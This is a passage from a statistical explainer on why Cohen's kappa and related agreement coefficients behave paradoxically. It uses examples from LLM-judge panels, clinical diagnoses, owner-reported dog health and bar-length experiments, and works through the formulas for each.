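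| Gemini 3 Pro v Gemma 3 4B | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-32B v Qwen3-14B | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.51 |

The judges' agreement rate was 21 points higher for GPT-5.1 versus GPT-4o than for the two closely matched Qwen models. Their kappa was also higher, but only by 8 points. A panel's kappa therefore tends to fall when one model clearly wins, but it isn't always lower than in a close contest.

Kappa is lower in the lopsided match-up only if chance disagreement shrinks by a larger proportion than actual disagreement. For GPT-5.1 v GPT-4o, actual disagreement was 15 per cent, compared with 36 per cent in the Qwen match-up. That is 42 per cent of the Qwen figure, while chance disagreement was 47 per cent of its Qwen figure, so kappa was higher. If the judges had disagreed about GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o in 17 per cent of cases, the two kappas would have been about equal. The order does reverse with Gemini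 v Gemma, where the judges agreed slightly less often than on GPT-5.1 v GPT-4o but had a higher kappa, although the panels were different.

### Which model wins depends on the group

GPT-5.1 doesn't beat GPT-4o everywhere. Its win rates on one of the two problem sets were:

| Version of the problem | Beginner | Intermediate | Researcher | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9% | 16% | 63% | 88% |
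| Rewritten for the user | 94% | 77% | 97% | 82% |
| Neutral paraphrase | 8% | 19% | 70% | 95% |

Most of these groups are very one-sided, but in different directions, so GPT-5.1's average win rate is only about 60 per cent. If kappa were calculated from all the verdicts together, chance disagreement would be about 0.49, and an observed agreement of 0.85 would give a kappa of about 0.7. The published 0.38 makes more sense as an average over smaller groups, because chance disagreement calculated separately for each of the twelve groups averages 0.25, close to the 0.24 that the published figures imply. The Qwen match-up is further evidence of averaging. It had only one pair of judges, yet its agreement and kappa both have standard deviations, so they must be averages over something other than pairs of judges.

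One-sided verdicts seem to explain the low kappa, but only within each group. Pooled kappa and the average kappa within groups are both reasonable measures. A pooled kappa would count the judges' agreement that a beginner would prefer GPT-4o's answers to the original problems and GPT-5.1's answers to the rewritten ones. The average within groups depends more on whether the judges agree about which problems go against the trend.

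All three judges also assessed their own answers: GPT-5.1 in both of its match-ups, GPT-OSS-20B in its match-up with GPT-5.1, and Qwen3-14B in the last match-up. But self-preference doesn't explain the lopsided results against GPT-4o. Without GPT-5.1's own votes, its win rate for the beginner was still 14 per cent on the original problems and 93 per cent on the rewritten ones.

Itzhak and colleagues also asked six graduate students to judge 32 comparisons. On the original problems, the students agreed with the LLM judges 89 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.78. But the sample contained only comparisons on which at least two LLM judges agreed, and the researchers chose shorter answers to make the task easier. These figures are therefore weak evidence about the comparisons that split the panel.

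### The same kappa at 72 and 88 per cent agreement

People produce the same pattern. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) paid 46 people to grade documents that search systems had retrieved. In each of 311 contests, three annotators graded the top five documents from two competing systems, without knowing which system had chosen which document. The researchers used each annotator's grades to score both lists and counted the higher-scoring list as that annotator's pick.

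Pairs of annotators agreed on 72.1 per cent of picks, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.42. That is close to the 0.44 that this rate of agreement would give if the two categories were equally common. One grading question was whether a document fully resolved the query on its own. Annotators answered "yes" 11.8 per cent of the time, and their answers had a kappa of 0.41 and an AC1 of 0.85.

Schmidt and colleagues don't give the raw agreement on that question, but either coefficient is enough to recover it. For kappa, chance agreement is 0.118² + 0.882², or 0.792, so

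Po = 0.792 + 0.411 × (1 − 0.792) = 0.88.

AC1 has a chance term of 2 × 0.118 × 0.882, or 0.208, so

Po = 0.208 + 0.846 × (1 − 0.208) = 0.88.

The annotators disagreed on 12 per cent of these answers and 28 per cent of picks, but kappa was almost the same for both. Although they agreed on 88 per cent of these answers overall, when one annotator gave the rare answer, "yes", another did so only 48 per cent of the time.

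A panel's average grade can be reliable even when individual annotators' grades are less so. Alpha for a single annotator's grade was 0.57, below the usual minimum, but the reliability of the panel's mean grade was 0.80, which is what the standard formula gives for three raters, 3 × 0.571/(1 + 2 × 0.571). However, averaging only helps with mistakes that raters make independently.

### Recording the winner by model or by position

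For the one-sided pair, kappa is 0.31 if a researcher records which model won each prompt, but about 0.92 if they record whether the first or second answer won. The following derivation shows why.

Let a and d again be the shares of prompts on which both judges chose A or both chose B, and let b and c be the two kinds of split. Suppose that a coin toss decides whose answer comes first on each prompt, and that the order doesn't affect the judges. On average, half of the joint votes for A are then joint votes for the first answer, and so are half of the joint votes for B. The expected shares become

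both choose the first answer = both choose the second answer = (a + d)/2

each kind of split = (b + c)/2.

In 100 prompts, that makes 48 joint votes for the first answer, 48 for the second, and two splits in each direction. Both positions win equally often, so chance agreement is 0.50 and

kappa = (0.96 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.92.

PABAK makes the same substitution in the formula, so position coding gives the same value in expectation. The coin tosses won't divide a real sample exactly in half, but this has little effect. If the joint votes fell 58 to 38 instead of 48 to 48, kappa would still be 0.917.

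In pass-or-fail grading, PABAK simply assumes that the two verdicts are equally likely by chance. Randomising the order of the answers justifies that assumption in a comparison, because a judge that ignores the answers then has an even chance of picking A. A high position-coded kappa is therefore good evidence that the judges respond to the same features of the answers, though those features might be length or a familiar style rather than quality.

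Coding choices by position hides whether the judges agree on which prompts A loses. Suppose two judges recognise A's answers by their style and each choose them on a random 95 per cent of prompts, regardless of quality. Their kappa is 0 when choices are coded by model, as it was for the earlier pair that picked A at that rate without reading anything, but 0.81 when choices are coded by position.

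Coding verdicts by model can hide position bias. Suppose two judges ignore the answers and each choose the second one 80 per cent of the time. They agree on 68 per cent of prompts, which is what chance predicts from their position habits, so kappa by position is 0. If the same verdicts are coded by model, each judge appears to choose A half the time. Chance agreement drops to 50 per cent and kappa rises to 0.36. PABAK is 0.36 under both codings, so it wouldn't expose the habit either.

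| Behaviour of the two judges | Kappa by model | Kappa by position |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided pair, unaffected by order | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Recognise A's answers and choose them on a random 95% of prompts | 0 | 0.81 |
| Ignore the answers and choose the second 80% of the time | 0.36 | 0 |

Some real judges come close to the last row. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models which of two answers had more of a given quality, such as clarity or detail. The two smallest, versions of Qwen3.5 with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, chose the answer shown second about 80 per cent of the time, even after the researchers swapped the order.

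Showing each pair in both orders reveals such a habit, but running the judge again doesn't, because the habit repeats. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested another set of 21 judges and found that Qwen 3 8B agreed with itself almost perfectly across repeated runs, with a reliability of 0.992, yet favoured one position about 69 per cent of the time. A researcher who has the votes and the order of the answers can calculate kappa under both codings without collecting more data.

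If the order is fixed, the two codings are identical, so position coding doesn't help. Norman and colleagues saw this with RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The usual way of loading the data puts the better answer first, so the correct verdict is always "first". Every judge therefore had a kappa of 0.000. After the researchers randomised the order, the kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

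### Why exact match and kappa were so far apart on MT-Bench

Norman and colleagues also compared their judges' verdicts with those of human experts on MT-Bench, a set of answer pairs. The share of verdicts that matched, which they call exact match, was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than Cohen's kappa. They attribute this gap to correcting for chance and call it "kappa deflation".

Chance correction alone can't produce a gap that large here. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge with the highest kappa, had an exact match of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. With two equally common verdicts, an agreement of 0.849 would give a kappa of 0.70. Norman and colleagues describe MT-Bench as having three balanced labels (A, B and tie) with chance agreement of about one third, but that would give a kappa of 0.77.

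With two balanced categories, the gap between agreement and kappa should equal the share of disagreements. The gap is close to that value on two of the study's three benchmarks, JudgeBench and RewardBench, which have a single better answer for each pair, but it is far from that value on MT-Bench.

| Benchmark | Mean exact match | Gap expected with two balanced categories | Reported mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|
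| MT-Bench | 0.83 | 17 points | 39 points |
| JudgeBench | 0.79 | 21 points | 24 points |
| RewardBench | 0.91 | 9 points | 10 points |

The likely reason is ties. Norman and colleagues say that exact match excludes comparisons that the human experts called a tie. They don't say whether kappa does too, but their description of three labels suggests that kappa includes ties. If so, the two figures cover different sets of comparisons.

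A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose people call a share t of comparisons a tie, and the judge never does. If the judge picks the right winner in a share e of the remaining comparisons, its agreement over all of them is (1 − t)e. Assume also that the judge and the human experts each choose the two answers equally often. Chance agreement is then (1 − t)/2, which gives

kappa = (2e − 1) × (1 − t)/(1 + t).

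The first factor is kappa without the ties, and the second is the fraction of it that remains when ties are included. Cao and colleagues used a different sample of 4,000 human verdicts from MT-Bench, of which 900 (22.5 per cent) were ties. At that rate the second factor is 0.775/1.225, so kappa falls to 63 per cent of its value without ties.

Claude Sonnet 4 had an exact match of 0.843. The formula gives it a kappa of 0.43, and the published value is 0.44. For the other judges, the published kappas are 0.01 to 0.07 above the formula's values, as expected if those judges sometimes correctly declared a tie. The match isn't proof, because the proportion of ties may differ between the two samples.

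Alpha provides a further check because it pools the judge's and humans' labels, so it falls below Cohen's kappa when the judge uses a label much less often than people do. For Claude Sonnet 4 on MT-Bench, alpha was 0.017 lower than kappa, and the model of a judge that never says "tie" predicts 0.018. On RewardBench, which has no ties, alpha and kappa are the same to three decimals for every judge.

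If this explanation is right, the study greatly overstates how much chance correction alone lowers agreement on MT-Bench. Correcting for chance accounts for only about 16 of the 40 points between Claude Sonnet 4's exact match and its kappa, and the other 24 or so come from bringing the ties back in.

With a given number of categories, chance agreement is lowest when the judge and the human labels use them all equally often, and it rises when both favour the same one. Norman and colleagues instead say that balanced labels raise chance agreement, and they attribute the smaller gaps on the other benchmarks to imbalanced labels. Their results don't support this either, because RewardBench has the smallest gap of the three even though randomising the order had balanced its labels.

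### What to do with ties

Including ties is reasonable, because a judge that names a winner where people see none has made a mistake. But choosing the worse answer is a different mistake, and a single kappa doesn't separate the two. To show which is more common, a study could report exact match and kappa on the comparisons with a winner, along with how often the judge and people each declare ties.

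Leaving out ties can also remove the variation required to calculate kappa. Suppose two judges both prefer A on 80 prompts and both declare a tie on ten. On another ten, they split, with each judge preferring A on five and declaring a tie on the other five. If ties count as a separate category, observed agreement is 0.90 and kappa is 0.61. If a researcher drops every prompt on which either judge declared a tie, only the 80 prompts on which both preferred A remain, so agreement is perfect and kappa is undefined.

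Verdicts that change when the answers swap places raise the same issue, because a researcher has to discard them, count them as ties or keep them in some other form. Cao and colleagues discarded them when measuring agreement on individual qualities. Their judges agreed on 88 per cent of the remaining comparisons of qualities but on only 74 per cent of overall winners. This supports the paper's main claim that judges largely agree on an answer's qualities but weigh them differently.

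The discarded verdicts made up most of the data. In a narrower analysis without the two smallest models, both judges in a pair gave a consistent verdict on a quality in only 30 per cent of comparisons when they chose the same overall winner, and in 22 per cent when they chose different ones. When Cao and colleagues kept the unresolved verdicts as a third category, agreement became higher on overall winners (mean kappa 0.49) than on individual qualities (0.43). The judges mostly agreed on which answer had more of a quality when both gave a clear verdict, but they often disagreed on whether there was a clear difference.

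## Clinical rater studies and experiments with known truth

Clinical researchers described the paradoxes long before anyone used LLM judges. In 1990, Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti published two papers titled "High agreement but low kappa" in the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology*. One described the problem for two observers giving yes-or-no verdicts, and the other, with Cicchetti as lead author, proposed a remedy.

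Their first paradox is the prevalence paradox, which they traced to very uneven totals. Their second is that kappa is higher when the observers lean towards opposite verdicts than when both lean the same way. Kappa is also higher when both lean the same way to different degrees than when the two observers' totals match exactly.

*Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes examples modelled on theirs, each with 100 cases. The last two columns follow from the counts.

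| Observers' totals | Both yes | Both no | Splits | Observed agreement | Kappa | Agreement on yes | Agreement on no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both near half | 40 | 45 | 9 and 6 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Both mostly yes | 80 | 5 | 10 and 5 | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| Both lean to yes | 45 | 15 | 15 and 25 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Lean opposite ways | 25 | 35 | 35 and 5 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

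Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed reporting specific agreement, shown in the last two columns, which is analogous to sensitivity and specificity in a diagnostic study. The observers disagree on 15 cases in each of the top two rows, but agreement on "no" drops from 0.86 to 0.40. The separate figures for "yes" and "no" show which answer has lower agreement, but not how much that matters.

The first paradox accounts for more than half of the rise in kappa between the bottom two rows. The observers who lean opposite ways say yes 45 per cent of the time on average, which is closer to an even split than the other pair's 65 per cent. Scott's pi, which ignores differences between the observers' totals, rises from 0.12 to 0.19 for this reason alone.

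The rest of the rise comes from the unequal totals and isn't necessarily a mistake. In the last row, one observer says yes to 60 cases and the other to 30, and 25 of those 30 are among the 60. The observers may rank the cases similarly and differ mainly in how much evidence they require. Feinstein and Cicchetti also considered dividing kappa by the highest value that the observers' totals allow, but found that this fixed neither paradox and seemed to make the second one worse. In the bottom two rows, it raises the values from 0.13 and 0.26 to 0.17 and 0.58, which widens the gap between them.

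### What constructed tables leave open

Constructed tables have no true diagnoses, so anyone using them to compare coefficients must first decide which table should score higher. In *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, Shankar and Bangdiwala thought observers with identical totals should score higher than observers with different ones. They compared two tables with observed agreement of 0.90. The first, where the totals are identical, has 85 joint yeses, five joint noes and five disagreements in each direction. The second has 70 joint yeses, 20 joint noes and ten disagreements, all in the same direction. AC1 is higher for the first table (0.88 against 0.84), as is Bangdiwala's B (0.88 against 0.85), but kappa is lower (0.44 against 0.74).

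They count this against kappa. But agreement on "no" is 0.50 in the first table and 0.80 in the second, so a researcher who cares about the rarer verdict would prefer kappa's ranking of the two tables.

In a third table from the same paper, the five cases that both observers rated "no" in the first table become cases that both rated "yes", while the ten disagreements stay the same. The observers now never agree on a "no", and kappa drops from 0.44 to −0.05, but AC1 and B both rise slightly, to about 0.89. The coefficients that Shankar and Bangdiwala found most stable are stable partly because they give little weight to the rare verdict.

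### Kappa and AC1 on real patients

*A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013) tested the two coefficients on diagnoses made at a hospital in Chiang Mai, Thailand. Gwet co-wrote the paper. Nine interviewers, seven of them psychiatrists, worked in pairs and decided which of 12 personality disorders each patient had. Four pairs saw enough patients to analyse (8 to 19 each), which gave 48 comparisons.

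Agreement averaged 97 per cent. Kappa averaged 0.82 but ranged from 0 to 1, while AC1 averaged 0.95 and never fell below 0.75. Kappa was 0 in four comparisons, and in each of them one interviewer diagnosed a single patient and the other diagnosed nobody. With ten patients, that gives an agreement of 90 per cent, an AC1 of 0.89 and a kappa of 0.

In another ten comparisons, neither interviewer diagnosed anyone. Kappa is undefined in such cases, but the paper records it as 1.000. Without those ten, the mean kappa is 0.77.

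The samples were too small for kappa to be informative in any one comparison. The 48 tables together contain 636 pairs of verdicts. Both interviewers diagnosed the disorder in 67 of them, neither did in 547, and they disagreed in 22. When one interviewer diagnosed a disorder, the other did too 86 per cent of the time, and Scott's pi for the pooled verdicts is 0.84. Pooling common and rare disorders probably raises that figure somewhat. Even so, it suggests that the interviewers could recognise the disorders and that the zeros reflect how few positive cases each pair of interviewers saw.

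Wongpakaran and colleagues conclude that AC1 is better because it changed little with prevalence and stayed close to the percentage of agreement. But AC1 can't fall below PABAK, so it would have stayed close to a high agreement rate even if the interviewers had assigned rare diagnoses at random.

The study shows how often kappa and AC1 diverge in practice and whether choosing one over the other would change a conclusion. For schizoid personality disorder, one pair of interviewers had a kappa of 0.57, which counts as moderate on the Landis–Koch scale, and an AC1 of 0.75, which counts as substantial. The study couldn't show which coefficient was nearer to the interviewers' true reliability, because nobody knew which patients really had the disorders.

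Researchers' descriptions of their raters sometimes help to decide between kappa and AC1. When three evaluators in the study by Zec and colleagues classified the design of 57 clinical trials, kappa was 0.23 and AC1 was 0.78. The researchers attribute the low kappa to the paradox, since most trials had a parallel design, but they also write that the evaluators lacked the expertise to recognise the less common designs. The low kappa therefore reflected a real weakness in the evaluators' classifications, which the high AC1 obscured.

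The paradox is an even poorer explanation for the low kappa on each trial's main endpoint (kappa 0.11, AC1 0.47), because the evaluators often disagreed. The published figures imply that pairs of evaluators gave the same verdict on about 54 per cent of trials, against 49 per cent expected by chance from their overall verdict rates. One evaluator chose "other" or "not specified" for 17 trials, another for four and the third for none.

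### Owners' reports against veterinary records

Medical records can serve as an imperfect stand-in for the truth. *Accuracy of owner-reported diagnoses for dogs enrolled in the Dog Aging Project* (Schmid, Sexton and colleagues, 2026) compared owners' reports of their dogs' health with vets' records. It covered just over 300 dogs, most chosen because the owner had reported at least one of the conditions below. The third column and Youden's J are calculated from the published counts, treating the vets' records as correct.

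| Condition | Agreement | Recorded cases that owners reported | Youden's J | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthopaedic | 0.85 | 61% | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Injury | 0.79 | 59% | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Infection | 0.73 | 54% | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Skin | 0.66 | 46% | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Dental | 0.44 | 30% | 0.26 | 0.13 | −0.12 |

Every measure ranks the conditions in the same order, so the choice of coefficient wouldn't change which reports a researcher trusts most. The dental row is a real example of the second paradox. Owners reported dental disease in 25 per cent of dogs, and vets recorded it in 79 per cent. Because owners usually reported no disease and vets usually recorded it, chance agreement under Cohen's definition is only 0.36, and kappa is positive while AC1 is negative.

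Kappa describes the owners' reports better than AC1 does here. Of the 76 owners who reported dental disease, 73 were right, but AC1 is below zero, which suggests that their reports were misleading. The main problem is that owners missed 70 per cent of recorded cases, which neither coefficient shows.

### Does the trouble start at 60 per cent?

Zec and colleagues base their threshold of 60 per cent prevalence on curves of kappa for two raters whose sensitivity and specificity are equal. Kraemer's formula provides a check on that figure if the raters also make their mistakes independently.

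Let D be the difference between the true shares of the two categories, so D is 0.2 when they divide 60–40. With J again standing for sensitivity + specificity − 1, the formula gives

kappa / (kappa at an even split) = (1 − D²)/(1 − J²D²).

At 60 per cent, D² is 0.04, so kappa has lost at most 4 per cent of its value, however inaccurate the raters are. The table covers percentages further from 50.

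| Accuracy of each rater | Kappa at 50% | 60% | 80% | 90% | 95% | Prevalence at which kappa has lost a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 79% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 85% |
| 95% | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 90% |
| 99% | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 97% |

The decline is gradual, with no sharp change at 60 per cent. Where it becomes serious depends on the raters' accuracy, which the researcher is usually trying to measure.

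The 60 per cent figure may have seemed reasonable because of the paper's own data. On overall trial quality, where 58 per cent of verdicts fell in the larger category, kappa (0.74) and AC1 (0.75) were almost equal. On the three questions where the coefficients diverged, the largest category held between 68 and 94 per cent of verdicts. But the evaluators also found some of those questions harder, so prevalence was not the only difference.

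### Bars of known length

*Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which the researchers knew every correct answer. More than 300 people in Asia, Europe and North America looked at bars on a screen and picked the longest. The researchers varied the number of bars (two, four, six or eight), the difference in length between the longest two (one to eight pixels), and how often the correct answer fell in the same category (50, 75 or 99 per cent of the time). They then drew from 9,950 pairs of real ratings to assemble 384 artificial sessions of 100 pairs each.

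They defined true reliability as observed agreement minus twice the share of items on which both raters gave the same wrong answer. They reasoned that people guess only between the two longest bars. Two people who both guess will then match on the right bar as often as on the wrong one, so the wrong matches are half of all matches due to luck.

| | Average | Average error | Share of variation in true reliability explained | Average at 50–50 | Average at 99–1 |
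|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reliability | 0.56 | – | – | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Observed agreement | 0.69 | 0.13 | 84% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| AC1 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 72% | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Bennett's S | 0.56 | 0.10 | 69% | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.24 | 0.32 | 31% | 0.37 | 0.04 |

Kappa fell by nearly 90% as the answers became one-sided, while the raters' true reliability hardly changed. Scott's pi and alpha behaved almost exactly like kappa. Plain agreement tracked true reliability best, though it was 13 points too high on average, and AC1 came closest to the true value. These results are strong evidence against treating a low kappa on one-sided data as a measure of rater skill.

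However, the averages make AC1 and S look more accurate than they are. Both rise with the number of categories, while true reliability barely does. With two bars, true reliability was 0.54, but AC1 averaged 0.47 and S averaged 0.40. With eight bars, true reliability was 0.58, but AC1 averaged 0.66 and S averaged 0.64. The overall average for S almost perfectly matched true reliability because its underestimates and overestimates cancelled out, which they can't do for a researcher with a single study.

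AC1 also overestimated the reliability of the worst raters. On the hardest task, a difference of one pixel, true reliability was 0.14. Kappa was closer to that, at 0.02, than AC1 was, at 0.39.

The raters didn't know how often each answer was correct, so they had no reason to habitually choose the common one. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often do expect one answer to be more common, and suggest a follow-up experiment. Leaving out such expectations matters for LLM judges, which may pass nearly everything by default. Zhao and colleagues also suggest subtracting 0.15 from observed agreement as a crude estimate of reliability. Two judges who each choose A on a random 99 per cent of prompts would agree 98 per cent of the time and score 0.83.

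### The definition of true reliability can decide the winner

If two raters each know the answer to 80 per cent of yes-or-no items and guess at random on the rest, each is right 90 per cent of the time, and they agree on 82 items in 100. Both know the answer on 64 of those items, one knows it and the other guesses correctly on 16, and both guess and happen to match on the remaining two.

The raters' reliability depends on how it is defined. Zhao and colleagues' definition removes only the matches in which both raters guessed, which leaves 0.80. The definition Gwet used removes all 18 matches in which either rater guessed, which gives 64/82, or 0.78. Counting only the items that both raters knew gives 0.64. On an evenly divided set of items, kappa, PABAK and AC1 are all exactly 0.64.

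Under this model, kappa at an even split is the square of Zhao and colleagues' true reliability, so it underestimates that reliability even when there is no paradox. Their results fit this well. In the sessions with two bars and an even split, kappa, AC1 and S all averaged about 0.37, while true reliability across the experiment averaged 0.555 with a standard deviation of 0.248. Squaring values with that mean and standard deviation gives an average of 0.555² + 0.248², or 0.37. Much of kappa's error in the experiment therefore comes from how true reliability is defined rather than from one-sided answers.

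The further drop at 99–1 does come from prevalence, and it isn't justified under any of the three definitions, because none of them depends on how the items are split between categories. But all three measure a rater's skill, not whether a given verdict can be trusted. Under the same model, a rater with a true reliability of 0.56 is right 78 per cent of the time, so at 99–1 nearly all of that rater's verdicts for the rare category are wrong, and kappa is close to zero.

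How raters guess when they are unsure also affects the result. *Restricted Quasi-Independent Model Resolves Paradoxical Behaviors of Cohen's Kappa* (Hertzberg, Xu and Haber, 2006) divides cases into easy ones, which both raters classify systematically, and difficult ones, which they classify at random. The true value is the share of cases on which the raters agree systematically. In this model, unsure raters choose each category about as often as it occurs rather than equally often, just as a doctor who knows that a disease is rare might seldom guess it. If both raters guess with the same category rates, Scott's pi equals the true value, however one-sided the cases are.

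Suppose 80 per cent of cases are easy and 95 per cent of the easy cases belong to category A. The true value is 0.80 in both rows below, and only the guessing differs.

| How both raters guess on the other 20% | Observed agreement | Scott's pi | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A 95% of the time | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Toss a fair coin | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

Pi is exactly right in the first row, and PABAK is exactly right in the second. The raters also tossed fair coins in Gwet's simulation, where AC1 did best. Pi would have done best in a simulation built on Hertzberg and colleagues' model whenever the raters guessed at the same rate.

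Hertzberg and colleagues also take a different view of the second paradox, arguing that raters with different habits are less likely to agree by chance, so the same observed agreement is better evidence of real agreement and should earn a higher score. Their index rises in that case. For two pathologists who classified 118 slides for cancer, and who differed noticeably in how often they found it, pi is 0.66 and the new index is 0.70.

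Grant, Button and Snook used a different standard, d-prime, which measures how well a rater distinguishes cases where something is present from cases where it is absent. They simulated raters with different levels of expertise, bias and attention, and compared five coefficients with d-prime. They endorsed Cohen's kappa and phi, nearly reversing Zhao and colleagues' ranking.

### Simulations that hold disagreement fixed

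Quarfoot and Levine (2016), in *How Robust Are Multirater Interrater Reliability Indices to Changes in Frequency Distribution?*, tested coefficients for larger panels and longer scales. They simulated eight raters scoring 100 items, on scales of every length from four to 11 points. They drew the first rater's scores from one of six distributions, from evenly spread to heavily skewed, and the other seven raters' scores from a second distribution centred on the first rater's score. Keeping the second distribution fixed while changing the first shows how far each coefficient depends on the mix of items. They repeated each combination 500 times, with quadratic weights. The simulation figures below are for the nine-point scale.

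Fleiss' kappa and alpha varied widely. With one of the tightest clusters of scores, alpha ranged from 0.43 to 0.94 depending on the items, while AC2 ranged only from 0.87 to 0.92. Across the five levels of real agreement, Fleiss' kappa varied by 0.35 to 0.65 and AC2 by 0.05 to 0.13. The weighted Brennan–Prediger coefficient was about as stable as AC2.

Quarfoot and Levine call a coefficient robust if it gives roughly the same result whatever the items. This test is weaker than Zhao and colleagues' because there is no true value to match, so a coefficient that always equalled 0.9 would pass perfectly. The test also puts alpha at a disadvantage by holding the raters' disagreement fixed while the items vary. With quadratic weights, alpha compares the raters' disagreement on each item with the variation among all the scores, so if the disagreement stays the same and the items become more alike,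 alpha has to fall.

In an example from Quarfoot and Levine, three teams of three raters each estimate the experience of seven pilots. One team's pilots are almost all novices, and its raters give 20 ones and a single two, so its Fleiss' kappa is −0.05. Another team's raters disagree about every pilot, but its pilots vary widely in experience, and it gets the highest kappa of the three. Quarfoot and Levine regard this as the opposite of what common sense suggests. They are right if agreement means closeness of scores, but only the second team has shown that it can tell a novice from a veteran.

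The same issue arose when eight experts rated 12 geometry problems on 14 qualities. Agreement on how authentic the problems were ranged from 0.11 to 0.74, depending on the coefficient. Quarfoot and Levine had selected the problems to differ in difficulty, without considering the other qualities. The coefficients were close together for difficulty, where the ratings were well spread.

Kappa and alpha did better than the Brennan–Prediger coefficient in the one condition where the other seven raters ignored the first and scored at random. They were consistently near zero, as they should be, while the Brennan–Prediger coefficient ranged from −0.09 to 0.09. That coefficient assumes that raters use every point on the scale equally often, as these raters did. Its error would have been much larger with raters who shared a strong preference for one score, but the simulation didn't include any.

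### An LLM judge scored against known answers

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) reports a similar test of a language model. Zhu assembled 210 short answers to science questions from prepared sentences, each with a checklist of ten points, so the correct verdict on every point was known. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, then judged which points each answer contained. It gave usable verdicts on 180 answers and was wrong on 4.7 per cent of points, nearly always by accepting a point that was missing.

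The statistic was KR-20, the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, which can be calculated from one judge's verdicts. It is high when answers that contain one point on a checklist tend to contain the others too. KR-20 was 0.52 for both the judge's verdicts and the correct verdicts, so a judge that made no mistakes would have got the same seemingly poor score.

The match was partly luck. KR-20 would have averaged 0.47 if the judge had made its mistakes independently, but they clustered in the same answers and questions, which raised the coefficient. More consistent mistakes looked like better reliability, as they do when panel members share errors.

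Zhu then simulated sets of answers with different spreads in quality. In every set, the judge's error rate was 4.72 per cent and the average answer contained half the points.

| Range of the answers' expected share of points | KR-20 |
|---|---|
| All 50% | 0.01 |
| 40% to 60% | 0.10 |
| 30% to 70% | 0.32 |
| 20% to 80% | 0.52 |
| 10% to 90% | 0.68 |

The same judge could get almost any score in this range, depending on the answers. A judge with twice the error rate could also score about the same. KR-20 was 0.45 with 10 per cent errors on answers ranging from 20 to 80 per cent, and 0.46 with 20 per cent errors on answers ranging from 10 to 90 per cent.

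Psychologists call this range restriction, meaning that any reliability ratio falls when the things being measured are too alike. It isn't the prevalence paradox, because Zhu kept the share of correct points at one half throughout, but the two problems are closely related. With pass-or-fail verdicts, items vary most when half the answers are good and very little when nearly all of them are, so one-sided data also have little range.

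Unlike KR-20, kappa is always 1 for judges who make no mistakes, as long as both verdicts occur. But if two judges each independently misjudged 4.72 per cent of good answers and 4.72 per cent of bad ones, their kappa would be 0.82 when half the answers were good and 0.15 when 99 per cent were.

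## Whether a low kappa is an error or a warning

Two judges who are right more than 95 per cent of the time can have a kappa of only 0.15. Many statisticians think this shows a fault in the formula, while others think the figure is correct and readers misinterpret it. *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) describes near-consensus support for two coefficients, Krippendorff's alpha in communication research and Cohen's kappa in other fields, and a growing number of complaints about both since 2013. Some of the exchanges have been bitter, partly because the two sides are often answering different questions.

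### The charge that kappa assumes too much guessing

Gwet supports the objection that kappa and pi treat every verdict as a possible guess with a formula much like Kraemer's, except that the two raters can differ in accuracy. If they are right with probabilities α₁ and α₂, whichever category an item belongs to, and make their mistakes independently, then

kappa = Qπ(1 − π)/[Qπ(1 − π) + (1 − Po)/2], with Q = (2α₁ − 1)(2α₂ − 1),

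where π is the share of items in one category. As π approaches 0 or 1, kappa falls to 0 for any two raters who sometimes disagree, however good they are. Scott's pi even drops slightly below zero if one rater is better than the other. Gwet concludes that both coefficients estimate chance agreement badly at the extremes.

In *Assumptions behind Intercoder Reliability Indices*, Zhao, Liu and Deng (2012) examined 22 indices and listed 24 assumptions behind them, illustrated with 13 paradoxes and nine "abnormalities". They argue that kappa, pi and alpha rest on the assumption that raters set a quota for each verdict in advance and guess to meet it.

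The general formula for these coefficients shows what they mean. It can be rearranged as

Po = Pe + (1 − Pe) × kappa.

Taken literally, this means that both judges reach the same verdict by luck on a share Pe of the items and think only about the rest, which no sensible judge would do. The one-sided pair, who each preferred model A on 97 of 100 prompts, would have agreed by luck on 94.18 prompts and judged the other 5.82. They would have agreed on 1.82 of those, and 1.82/5.82 is their kappa of 0.31.

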